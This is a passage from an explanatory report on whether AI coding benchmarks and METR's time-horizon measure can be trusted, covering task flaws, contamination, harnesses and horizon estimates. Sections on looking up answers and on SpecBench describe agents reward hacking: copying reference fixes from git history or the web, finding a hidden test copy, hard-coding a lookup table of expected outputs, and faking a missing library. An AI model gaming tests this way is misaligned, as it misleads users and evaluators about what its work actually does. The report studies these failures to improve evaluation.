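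In October 2026 the team ran seven models from six developers, five times on each task. "Solved" in this table means full credit.

| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (99 tasks) | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
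| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

The first two columns of numbers differ so much because agents often did most of a task without finishing it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored at least 0.4 on 83% of its runs but earned full credit on only about a quarter. The average score is more relevant to someone who plans to finish the work by hand, and the share with full credit to someone who plans to merge it without reading it.

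The last two columns show again that Claude Opus 5.5 is the more capable of the two leaders and GPT-6 Astra the more consistent. Opus succeeded completely in 133 of its 500 runs. Those successes covered 47 tasks, and it solved about one in five of those tasks every time. Astra had 117 complete successes on only 36 tasks, but it solved about two in five of those tasks every time.

Five runs measure either property only roughly. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task, it will succeed in all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵), so luck probably helped with some of the nine and the 15. If it has a 10% chance, it will fail all five runs 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the counts of 47 and 36 probably leave out some tasks that the models could occasionally do.

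Opus's 3.6-point lead in the average score may also be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to +9.7. The two models scored at least 40 points apart on 14 tasks, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six, so the better choice depends heavily on the task. Astra also took far fewer steps, with a median of 33 per run compared with 160 for Opus.

The team discarded and reran any run that hit the limit on steps or output. This slightly inflates some models' scores, because a user would count such a run as a failure. There were 27 of these reruns with Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

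### What a low score can show

Scores on ExpertCrowd-SWE are low largely because the team kept tasks that the leading models found hard. The team tried each task on Claude Opus 5 during development. A hypothetical agent that reliably solves 1,900 of 2,000 tasks and always fails the other 100 would score zero on a benchmark made only of those 100, even though it can solve 95% of the full set.

Dan and colleagues published SWE-Bench Pro V2 results for both the full set and a "Hard" group of 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 30 of the Hard tasks (58.8%) and about 98% of the other 591, so the Hard score alone badly understates its performance on the full set.

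The choice of benchmark can make an even larger difference. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed about 72% of the tasks on DeepSWE, which gives no partial credit, but earned full credit on only 3% of its runs on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Vrdoljak and colleagues caution that the two benchmarks use different measures, harnesses and kinds of task. Neither figure measures how often the model would succeed at everyday programming, because neither benchmark is a random sample of that work.

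A low score on tasks selected for difficulty is weak evidence that AI systems have a general limit, but it does show that they currently fail at particular tasks, which matters to anyone with a similar task. Low scores are more informative when models from different developers all fail at the same task. On one ExpertCrowd-SWE task, about how a login service tracks its cookies, no model averaged more than 21.8%.

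When every system fails a task, the cause can be a flaw in the benchmark. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks whose instructions they had corrected. Every system they had tried on the original version had failed 18 of them. Once the instructions stated what the tests required, all the leading systems solved 15.

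## Can coding benchmark scores be trusted?

Coding benchmarks can reveal large differences between models, but a score can be wrong by ten points or more in either direction. It is too low when the grader rejects correct work. A hidden test for the login bug might require the exact message "Password required" when the bug report never mentioned those words. It is too high when the grader accepts incomplete work, or when contamination or reward hacking lets a model pass. These errors can offset each other, so a benchmark with many faulty tasks and leaked answers may still produce a believable score.

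### OpenAI's two audits

To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three engineers check each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for faults. By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks explained the slowdown. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

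That figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely. Jarmak calculates that about 82 of the chosen tasks are flawed, or 16.4% of all 500. The 362 tasks OpenAI didn't choose may have faults too, particularly tests that are too easy to pass.

OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision; 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) were judged broken this way. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two counts and led it to withdraw its recommendation of the benchmark.

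Dan and colleagues checked all 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480. Of those, 247 had faults in the grading software or the test environment, and 21 received miscellaneous edits. The remaining 212, or 29% of the benchmark, had faults in their instructions or tests. That share is close to OpenAI's estimate, but the comparison is rough because the two teams classified faults differently.

One of the four main flaws OpenAI describes is overly strict tests, which require details of the code that the instructions never specify. For example, one task in SWE-bench Verified was to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the instructions, so a working solution that used a different name would fail.

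Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce and an agent could not reasonably infer. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but the tests covered all three that the original fix had dealt with. Misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. In one case that Dan and colleagues found, the instructions said a function would receive one type of object, but the test passed it another.

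Low-coverage tests, by contrast, check too little, so incomplete work passes. Dan and colleagues describe a request to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse. The tests covered only what happened when something went wrong, so a cache that never stored anything would pass. Researchers had found similar problems in the original SWE-bench. According to *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026), two earlier studies found that solve rates fell by more than half after researchers filtered out leaked solutions and weak tests.

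### How a model can pass a broken task

If 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task and no broken ones will score 70%. The best score in June 2026 was 80.3%, so at least 10.3 percentage points would have come from broken tasks, which means the model would have passed at least 34% of them (10.3 ÷ 30). If it solved only 90% of the sound tasks, it would have passed 58% of the broken ones.

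In general, for a score s and a broken share b:

share of broken tasks passed ≥ (s − (1 − b)) / b

The minimum is 28% if the AI-assisted review's count of broken tasks is correct, and 42% if the engineers' count is. The same reasoning applies to SWE-bench Verified, where *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports a top score of 97% in September. The top-scoring model failed only 15 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had found extremely difficult or impossible.

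Low-coverage tests explain part of this, because they are easy to pass. They were the problem the engineers named most often for 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks. But by the engineers' count, at least 14.4 points of the model's score came from broken tasks, so at least five points came from tasks with other faults. A capable model might sometimes pass those by guessing an unstated detail from the project's conventions, remembering the original fix, or finding a copy of it.

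OpenAI found evidence of memorization when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One Django task needed a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the instructions did not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1.

### How researchers detect contamination

Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data, so they test whether a model can give answers that it could hardly have worked out. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models a bug report and the project's name, but none of the code, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On tasks from popular projects outside the benchmark, the best reported result was 53%. A gap remained when the researchers excluded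 bug reports that mentioned the file.

This result alone does not prove that a model memorised the task, because general familiarity with Django might be enough to guess the file. In a second experiment, the researchers deleted the functions that the human fix had changed and asked models to write them again. They measured what share of five-token sequences in the output exactly matched the human code. For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 18.2% on mostly newer issues from the same projects. General familiarity with a project should help with both, so the difference suggests the model memorised particular fixes.

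For its February audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models over 15 turns about each task, changing its approach as it went. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced Django's new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers where it belonged.

These tests show that models have seen some of the answers, but not how much that raises their scores. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by disguising the projects. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the part near the bug without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`.

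The disguise lowered four models' scores on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 points. It did not lower their scores on tasks created after the models' release, though the agents had to do more work. This is good evidence that the drop on SWE-bench Verified came from losing familiar clues rather than from the tasks becoming harder. The models included GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, which are well behind the current leaders, so the size of the effect may now be different.

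### Looking up the answer

An agent that doesn't remember a fix may still be able to find it. The fixes behind SWE-bench tasks are public and often on the web. A fix may also be in the project's git history, the record of its changes, if the benchmark's makers failed to remove later entries.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports an audit by Cursor, which makes coding tools. An AI judge read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum setting, on SWE-Bench Pro. It concluded that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the git history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

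Claude could evidently solve many of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up. Those fixes accounted for about 55 points of its original score, but its score fell by only 14 when Cursor blocked access. Dan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a frontier model that had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks. The model still solved 237 of those tasks with GitHub blocked.

Looking up answers could explain how models pass broken tasks, since a score of 73.0% requires passing only about 10% of them. But it may not explain the 80.3% score. R&D World lists Anthropic's own figure for Claude Opus 4.8 as 69.2%, which is much closer to Cursor's sealed result than to its unsealed one, so Anthropic may already have limited access to the answers.

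A score that depends on published answers is a poor predictor of how an agent will handle a bug that nobody has fixed. Looking up an existing fix is still sensible at work, and Jain accepts that some benchmarks should allow it.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, looked for deliberate cheating in successful runs from several generations of models. They counted a task if the model had cheated in at least one passing run. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of tasks counted was 24% for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5 and 11% for Claude Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it was 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra. The newest models may behave better, or they may have had fewer opportunities to cheat, because the researchers did not hold constant the models' access to the internet and git history.

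Training can encourage this behaviour by rewarding any solution that passes. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a model whose SWE-Bench Pro score jumped 20% over a weekend of training, to about 64%, with no similar jump on other benchmarks. The model had learned to find the reference solution in the git history.

### Writing programs that only pass the tests

When an agent can see the tests, it can write a program that passes them and does little else. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured this with 30 tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately. The held-out tests, which the agent never sees, combine the features without adding new requirements. The researchers define the "reward hacking gap" as:

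gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

In the most extreme case they describe, OpenAI's Codex agent was asked to build a compiler that would translate programs written in C into a form a processor can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and recorded their outputs. It then wrote a 2,900-line table that matched each test program to its recorded output. The resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

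Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the search chose the table instead because it scored higher on the visible tests.

Such deliberate cheating was rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests, because its code for grouping records could not use columns from joined tables. Zhao and colleagues include this gap between visible and held-out scores in their measure of reward hacking, but the agent may simply have been unable to build a better database. The gap is more useful as a measure of how much visible tests overstate a program's quality, whatever the cause.

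Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code, although program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points.

Hard-coding the expected outputs would not work on SWE-bench, because the agent can't see the tests. The risk is greater for programmers who let an agent work against their own visible tests and then trust the result.

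### The harness and the choice of tasks

Even when the tasks are sound and agents don't cheat, the choice of harness can change which model ranks first. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), compares developers' published scores with CAIS's own results in a simple terminal harness. OpenAI reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4, ahead of the 53.4% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6. In CAIS's harness, Claude led by 56.7% to 50.5%.

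The older GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in the simple one. Its 23.3% on SWE-Bench Pro came from Scale Labs, which tested it in a third harness, SWE-Agent. The apparent rise from that score to 80.3% may therefore partly reflect better harnesses, not only better models.

The choice of tasks adds another uncertainty, because a different but equally reasonable set would give a different score. If each task counts as a pass or a fail, a 95% confidence interval for the score is roughly:

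score ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the solve rate and n is the number of tasks. At a solve rate of 80%, the margin of error is 7.8 points with 100 tasks and 2.9 points with 731. Running the agent again on the same tasks does not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the choice of tasks. On the 100 tasks of ExpertCrowd-SWE, which gives partial credit, Vrdoljak and colleagues calculated margins of 3.3 to 5.5 points from the choice of tasks and only 0.4 to 1.9 points from variation between runs.

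Comparisons between models are more precise when both attempt the same tasks, since an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Claude Opus 5.5 outscored Claude Fable 5.1 on 82 of the 100 tasks, which is clear evidence of a difference, but it outscored GPT-6 Astra on only 53, which is much weaker evidence. These calculations account only for chance in which tasks were sampled, so a benchmark with leaked answers or faulty tests can have a small margin of error and still be badly wrong.

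### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to repair the tasks. Dan and colleagues corrected unclear instructions, then had an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution write code from the corrected version. They kept a correction only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the project. But the original solutions were public before the current models were released, so high scores on the repaired benchmark may still partly reflect memorization.

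Evaluators also block the internet, remove the git history and grade each change in a fresh copy of the project. The fresh copy matters because some agents that could not download a missing software library made a fake one, which passed in their own workspace but failed in the fresh copy.

Blocking one shortcut in a benchmark task may leave another open. Luo and colleagues sealed the git history of one task and confirmed that a known trick no longer worked. In seven new attempts, one agent found a copy of the hidden test elsewhere in the environment.

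Models are less likely to have memorised the answers to new tasks. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live still add tasks regularly, according to *Beyond Passing Tests*, but each batch is safe from memorisation only for models trained before it appeared. LiveCodeBench Pro's latest public set covers July to September 2025, so 2026 models may have trained on it.

Vrdoljak and colleagues went further and kept 76 of their 100 original tasks private. For nearly half of the tasks, they also tested the grader on extra sample solutions, such as correct alternatives that had to pass and cheats that had to fail. These steps guard against leaked fixes and faulty grading, though maintainers may still reject code that passes. Most of the projects are public, so models may have been trained on the surrounding code. Outsiders can inspect only the 24 public tasks.

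## How long a programming task can AI complete, and how dependably?

METR's time horizon gives a better idea of how big a job an AI agent can handle than a benchmark score such as 67%, because it measures tasks by how long they take humans. By May 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about 16 hours at a 50% success rate and four hours at 80%, both for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. But Naam estimates that on the work companies give their own agents, the agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because METR and the companies time different people doing different kinds of work.

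A time horizon measures how hard a task is rather than how long an agent spends on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The task has to be one connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

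### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's current collection has 228 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person at most 30 seconds. Another 157 come from HCAST, a set of mostly technical tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and five are AI research problems that take at least eight hours. Marcus and Davis describe one of the longer programming tasks, matching incoming payments and avoiding duplicates across time zones and currencies. Its instructions are 3,000 words long, and people take an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to complete it, according to METR's data.

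METR gets times like this by paying professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. For times of two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours (√(2 × 8)), while the ordinary average is five. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length.

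The agent then attempts each task several times (METR currently usually runs six attempts), and a program marks each attempt as a pass or fail. People review any attempts that look like reward hacking.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

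Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The fitting procedure chooses h and β to make the agent's actual passes and failures as likely as possible. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The formula uses logarithms so that going from one minute to two counts as much as going from four hours to eight.

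Rearranging the formula gives the task length for any success rate:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% success, this becomes h × (1/4)^(1/β).

### One model at several levels of success

In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of four hours and 49 minutes. At 80%, the horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two estimates imply a slope of about 0.58, which is enough to calculate the rest of the curve.

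| Predicted chance of success | Human time for the task |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7 seconds |
| 95% | Just under 2 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 33% | 16 hours |

The same model could therefore be rated as able to complete five-hour tasks or only two-minute tasks, depending on how often the user needs it to be right. Marcus objects to the 50% standard for this reason in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, where he calls it a low bar and points out that there are no data for success rates of 95% or 99%.

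METR replies that it can't measure a 99% horizon accurately. It would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. The top rows of the table come from extending a curve well beyond the data it was fitted to, so they aren't good evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 was dependable for only seven seconds' worth of work.

Even the 80% figure depends on the shape of the curve. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and the formula can fit those failures only by flattening the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon. When METR tried other reasonable curves on recent models, the 80% horizons rose by up to 100% and the 50% horizons fell by up to 35%.

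An AI system can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean it has an even chance on each task of that length. GPT-5's 50% horizon was around two hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which of these groups a task belonged to could rely on GPT-5 for far longer work than its 80% horizon suggests.

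### The results up to Claude Mythos Preview

GPT-2, a model from 2019, could complete tasks that take a programmer about two seconds (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). The table gives later results on METR's current tasks. METR calculates the confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
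|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
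| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5 to 66 hours |

Some of these numbers differ from the ones above because METR changed its task set in early 2026. It also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that March, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Only the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements and posted a notice that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Marcus gives the model's horizon as 16 hours, and Naam gives it as four hours at an 80% success rate.

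### Why the measure fails at long horizons

METR needs many tasks that a model fails to find the length at which it fails half the time, but few of its tasks are hard enough for the newest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the results give a lower limit for its time horizon but almost no upper limit. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14½ hours to eight or 20.

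Near this limit, a model's 50% horizon can fall even when its results improve. In one experiment, METR altered the record of Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because without the failures on easy tasks the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

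The human completion times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are probably the ones whose lengths METR has overestimated most. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR considers anything from no change to a 60% reduction possible.

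These problems mostly concern the exact length of the longest horizons. The low end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is five hours, more than 40 times the high end for GPT-4. The gain since 2023 is so much larger than the measurement error that it can't be explained by it, but METR's data aren't precise enough to show whether a given new model is 20% or 200% better than the last.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR for adding few tasks between 2025 and 2026 and for not testing models in Claude Code or Codex, the harnesses that programmers use. METR now lists both among the harnesses it chooses from.

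### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger set of evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old set, along with more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

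Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. In one test, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, but newer models did better. Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

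Open-ended tasks don't solve METR's measurement problem. A program can grade a repaired payment system any number of times, but an expert has to read each proposed evaluation, and experts can disagree. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers who describe AI as a normal technology, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

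METR has also tried measuring AI agents' abilities in money instead of time. Its "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested the idea on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and very roughly estimated that human contributors spend $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

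Six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. This kind of test measures partial progress and has no maximum task length that models could eventually exceed. But the agents started from a program that people had already improved dozens of times, so the results may not apply to a project with easy improvements left.

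### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can measure agents on work that somebody actually wanted done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed research tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also depend heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, and 43% for building research infrastructure. According to the article, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take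 people considerable effort to correct.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's acknowledgment that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If researchers learned which jobs agents often fail and stopped assigning them, the success rate would go up without any improvement in the agents. Researchers might also trust better agents with harder jobs, which would hold the rate down.

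Under METR's formula, OpenAI's October rates imply a 50% horizon of about two hours and 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. These estimates treat tasks of two to four hours as lasting 2.8 hours and tasks of four to eight hours as lasting 5.7. The 80% figure is rough because it requires extending the curve to tasks much shorter than any it was fitted to.

Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, but starts from OpenAI's success rates over a wider range of task lengths and raises the result to allow for tool errors and for researchers who gave agents ambiguous or impossible tasks. Because the methods differ, some of the agreement must be luck. Naam's figure for Google, which has published similar data for only one period, is nine minutes.

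Naam compares these horizons with those METR's trend would predict for current models. METR had not measured the newest models, so the prediction uses those models' scores on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. In METR's data, the 80% horizon doubles with each gain of about five points on this index. The predicted horizon is roughly nine hours at OpenAI, 33 times as long as the one Naam finds there, and roughly six hours at Google, 41 times as long.

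### How much of the gap each cause explains

Some comparisons make the gap look larger by mixing success levels. Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours on METR's tasks is 60 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, but the 16 hours is for 50% success and the 16 minutes is for 80%.

| Tasks and models | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview | About 16 hours | 4 hours |
| METR's tasks, autumn 2026 models (extrapolated) | About 35 hours | About 9 hours |
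| OpenAI's research tasks, October 2026 | About 2 hours 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |
| Google's internal tasks | – | About 9 minutes |

The 35-hour estimate is based on the assumption that success falls with task length for newer models as it did for Claude Mythos Preview. It falls within Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours, which Naam cites. If it is about right, the gap between the horizons on METR's tasks and OpenAI's is 33-fold at 80% success and about 16-fold at 50%. Using 50% success instead of 80% lengthens the apparent horizon by a factor of four on METR's tasks and about eight on OpenAI's.

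Familiarity with the work could explain much of what remains. Suppose a login page fails because of one faulty line. A contractor who has never seen the project might spend 110 minutes learning how it works and ten minutes fixing it, while the person who maintains it would need only ten minutes. If an agent fixed the bug, METR would record a success on a two-hour task, while a company that counts its own engineers' time would record the same fix as a success on a ten-minute task.

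METR agrees that its times are probably too long for an expert at work, and says a two-hour task is best understood as two hours for a new hire or freelancer. Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field could be as much as ten times faster. The 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold if experts were ten times faster, but only to 11-fold if they were three times faster.

Witkin also objects to how METR obtained its human times. In the original study, METR used 286 successful timings for 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task, and found its testers mainly through its staff's professional network. It paid them by the hour, which Witkin argues gave them a reason to work slowly. But METR also offered bonuses for speed, including one for beating everyone else's time, which weakened that incentive.

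If slow or unfamiliar testers made every task look three times as long as it is, all the horizons would be three times too long, but they would still double just as often. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with task length. METR suspects that this is partly true, since the tasks whose length it most likely overestimated are the longest ones.

**The kind of task** also matters, and its effect is the hardest to separate from the others. METR's original study listed five ways its tasks differ from ordinary work. A program can grade them, they involve no other people or agents, resources are rarely limited, a single mistake seldom has serious consequences, and the environment doesn't change unless the agent changes it. METR also scored the tasks for messiness, using 16 such features. Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half and argues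 that this should have been the main result. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentage is out of date, but the objection still applies to a collection of mostly clean tasks.

METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It later found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was graded automatically.

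OpenAI's own data suggest how large the effect could be. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for serving systems. On the curve fitted to OpenAI's October rates, that fall would normally require tasks about 40 times longer. Shorter monitoring tasks may explain some of the gap, but the kind of work could plausibly explain the rest, or even all of it. Dividing the gap exactly would require timing both people who know a codebase and people who don't on the tasks that agents attempt there.

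**Leaked answers** probably explain less. Witkin found public solutions for about a third of the HCAST task families that could be checked. METR says about 15% of its current tasks are public, and leaving them out usually changes a model's 50% horizon by only 5% to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 is an exception, as its horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes without them, almost entirely because of the few AI research problems. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

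### Whether the trend can be extended

From 2019 to 2025, METR's 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. On the current tasks, the doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, use METR's later data and get 129 days for the period since 2023. They treat projections from that figure as an extrapolation, not a forecast.

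These rates lead to very different predictions within a year. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. A year later, the horizon would be about 44 hours (roughly one working week) at the slowest rate, 83 hours at the middle rate and 206 hours (roughly five working weeks) at the fastest.

Changing the tasks can also change the trend. When METR revised its set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because its estimates for versions of GPT-4 fell and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* treats the faster trend as confirmed, but includes a scenario in which growth slows to one doubling every seven months by the end of 2026. *WeirdML time horizons* finds a doubling time of about five months on a different benchmark, using a language model's estimates of how long the tasks take humans. This makes it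 less likely that the growth is specific to METR's tasks, though both benchmarks consist of work that a computer can grade.

If Marcus and Davis are right about the vertical axis, the graph can't support any prediction. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that benchmarks can rank models but can't show how many times better one is than another. If so, GPT-5 is not 5,400 times more capable than GPT-2 just because it could handle tasks 5,400 times longer. But GPT-5 still completed work that used to take people hours, which is what most users of the graph care about.

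METR defends the exponential curve because it fitted the results from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises without limit as it approaches a particular date. METR had also seen no sign of a slowdown. But a good fit to past results doesn't mean that the causes of the growth will last, and METR's data from before 2026 can't reveal any later slowdown.

METR also expects dependability to improve at a similar rate, because its 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends. OpenAI's figures for 2026 give some reason for doubt. Applying METR's formula to them gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 51 minutes in March to two hours and 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough, since each is based on two success rates, and researchers may have changed what they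 delegated. But Naam, who had OpenAI's month-by-month data, also found that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

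## Why do coding agents fail on long projects?

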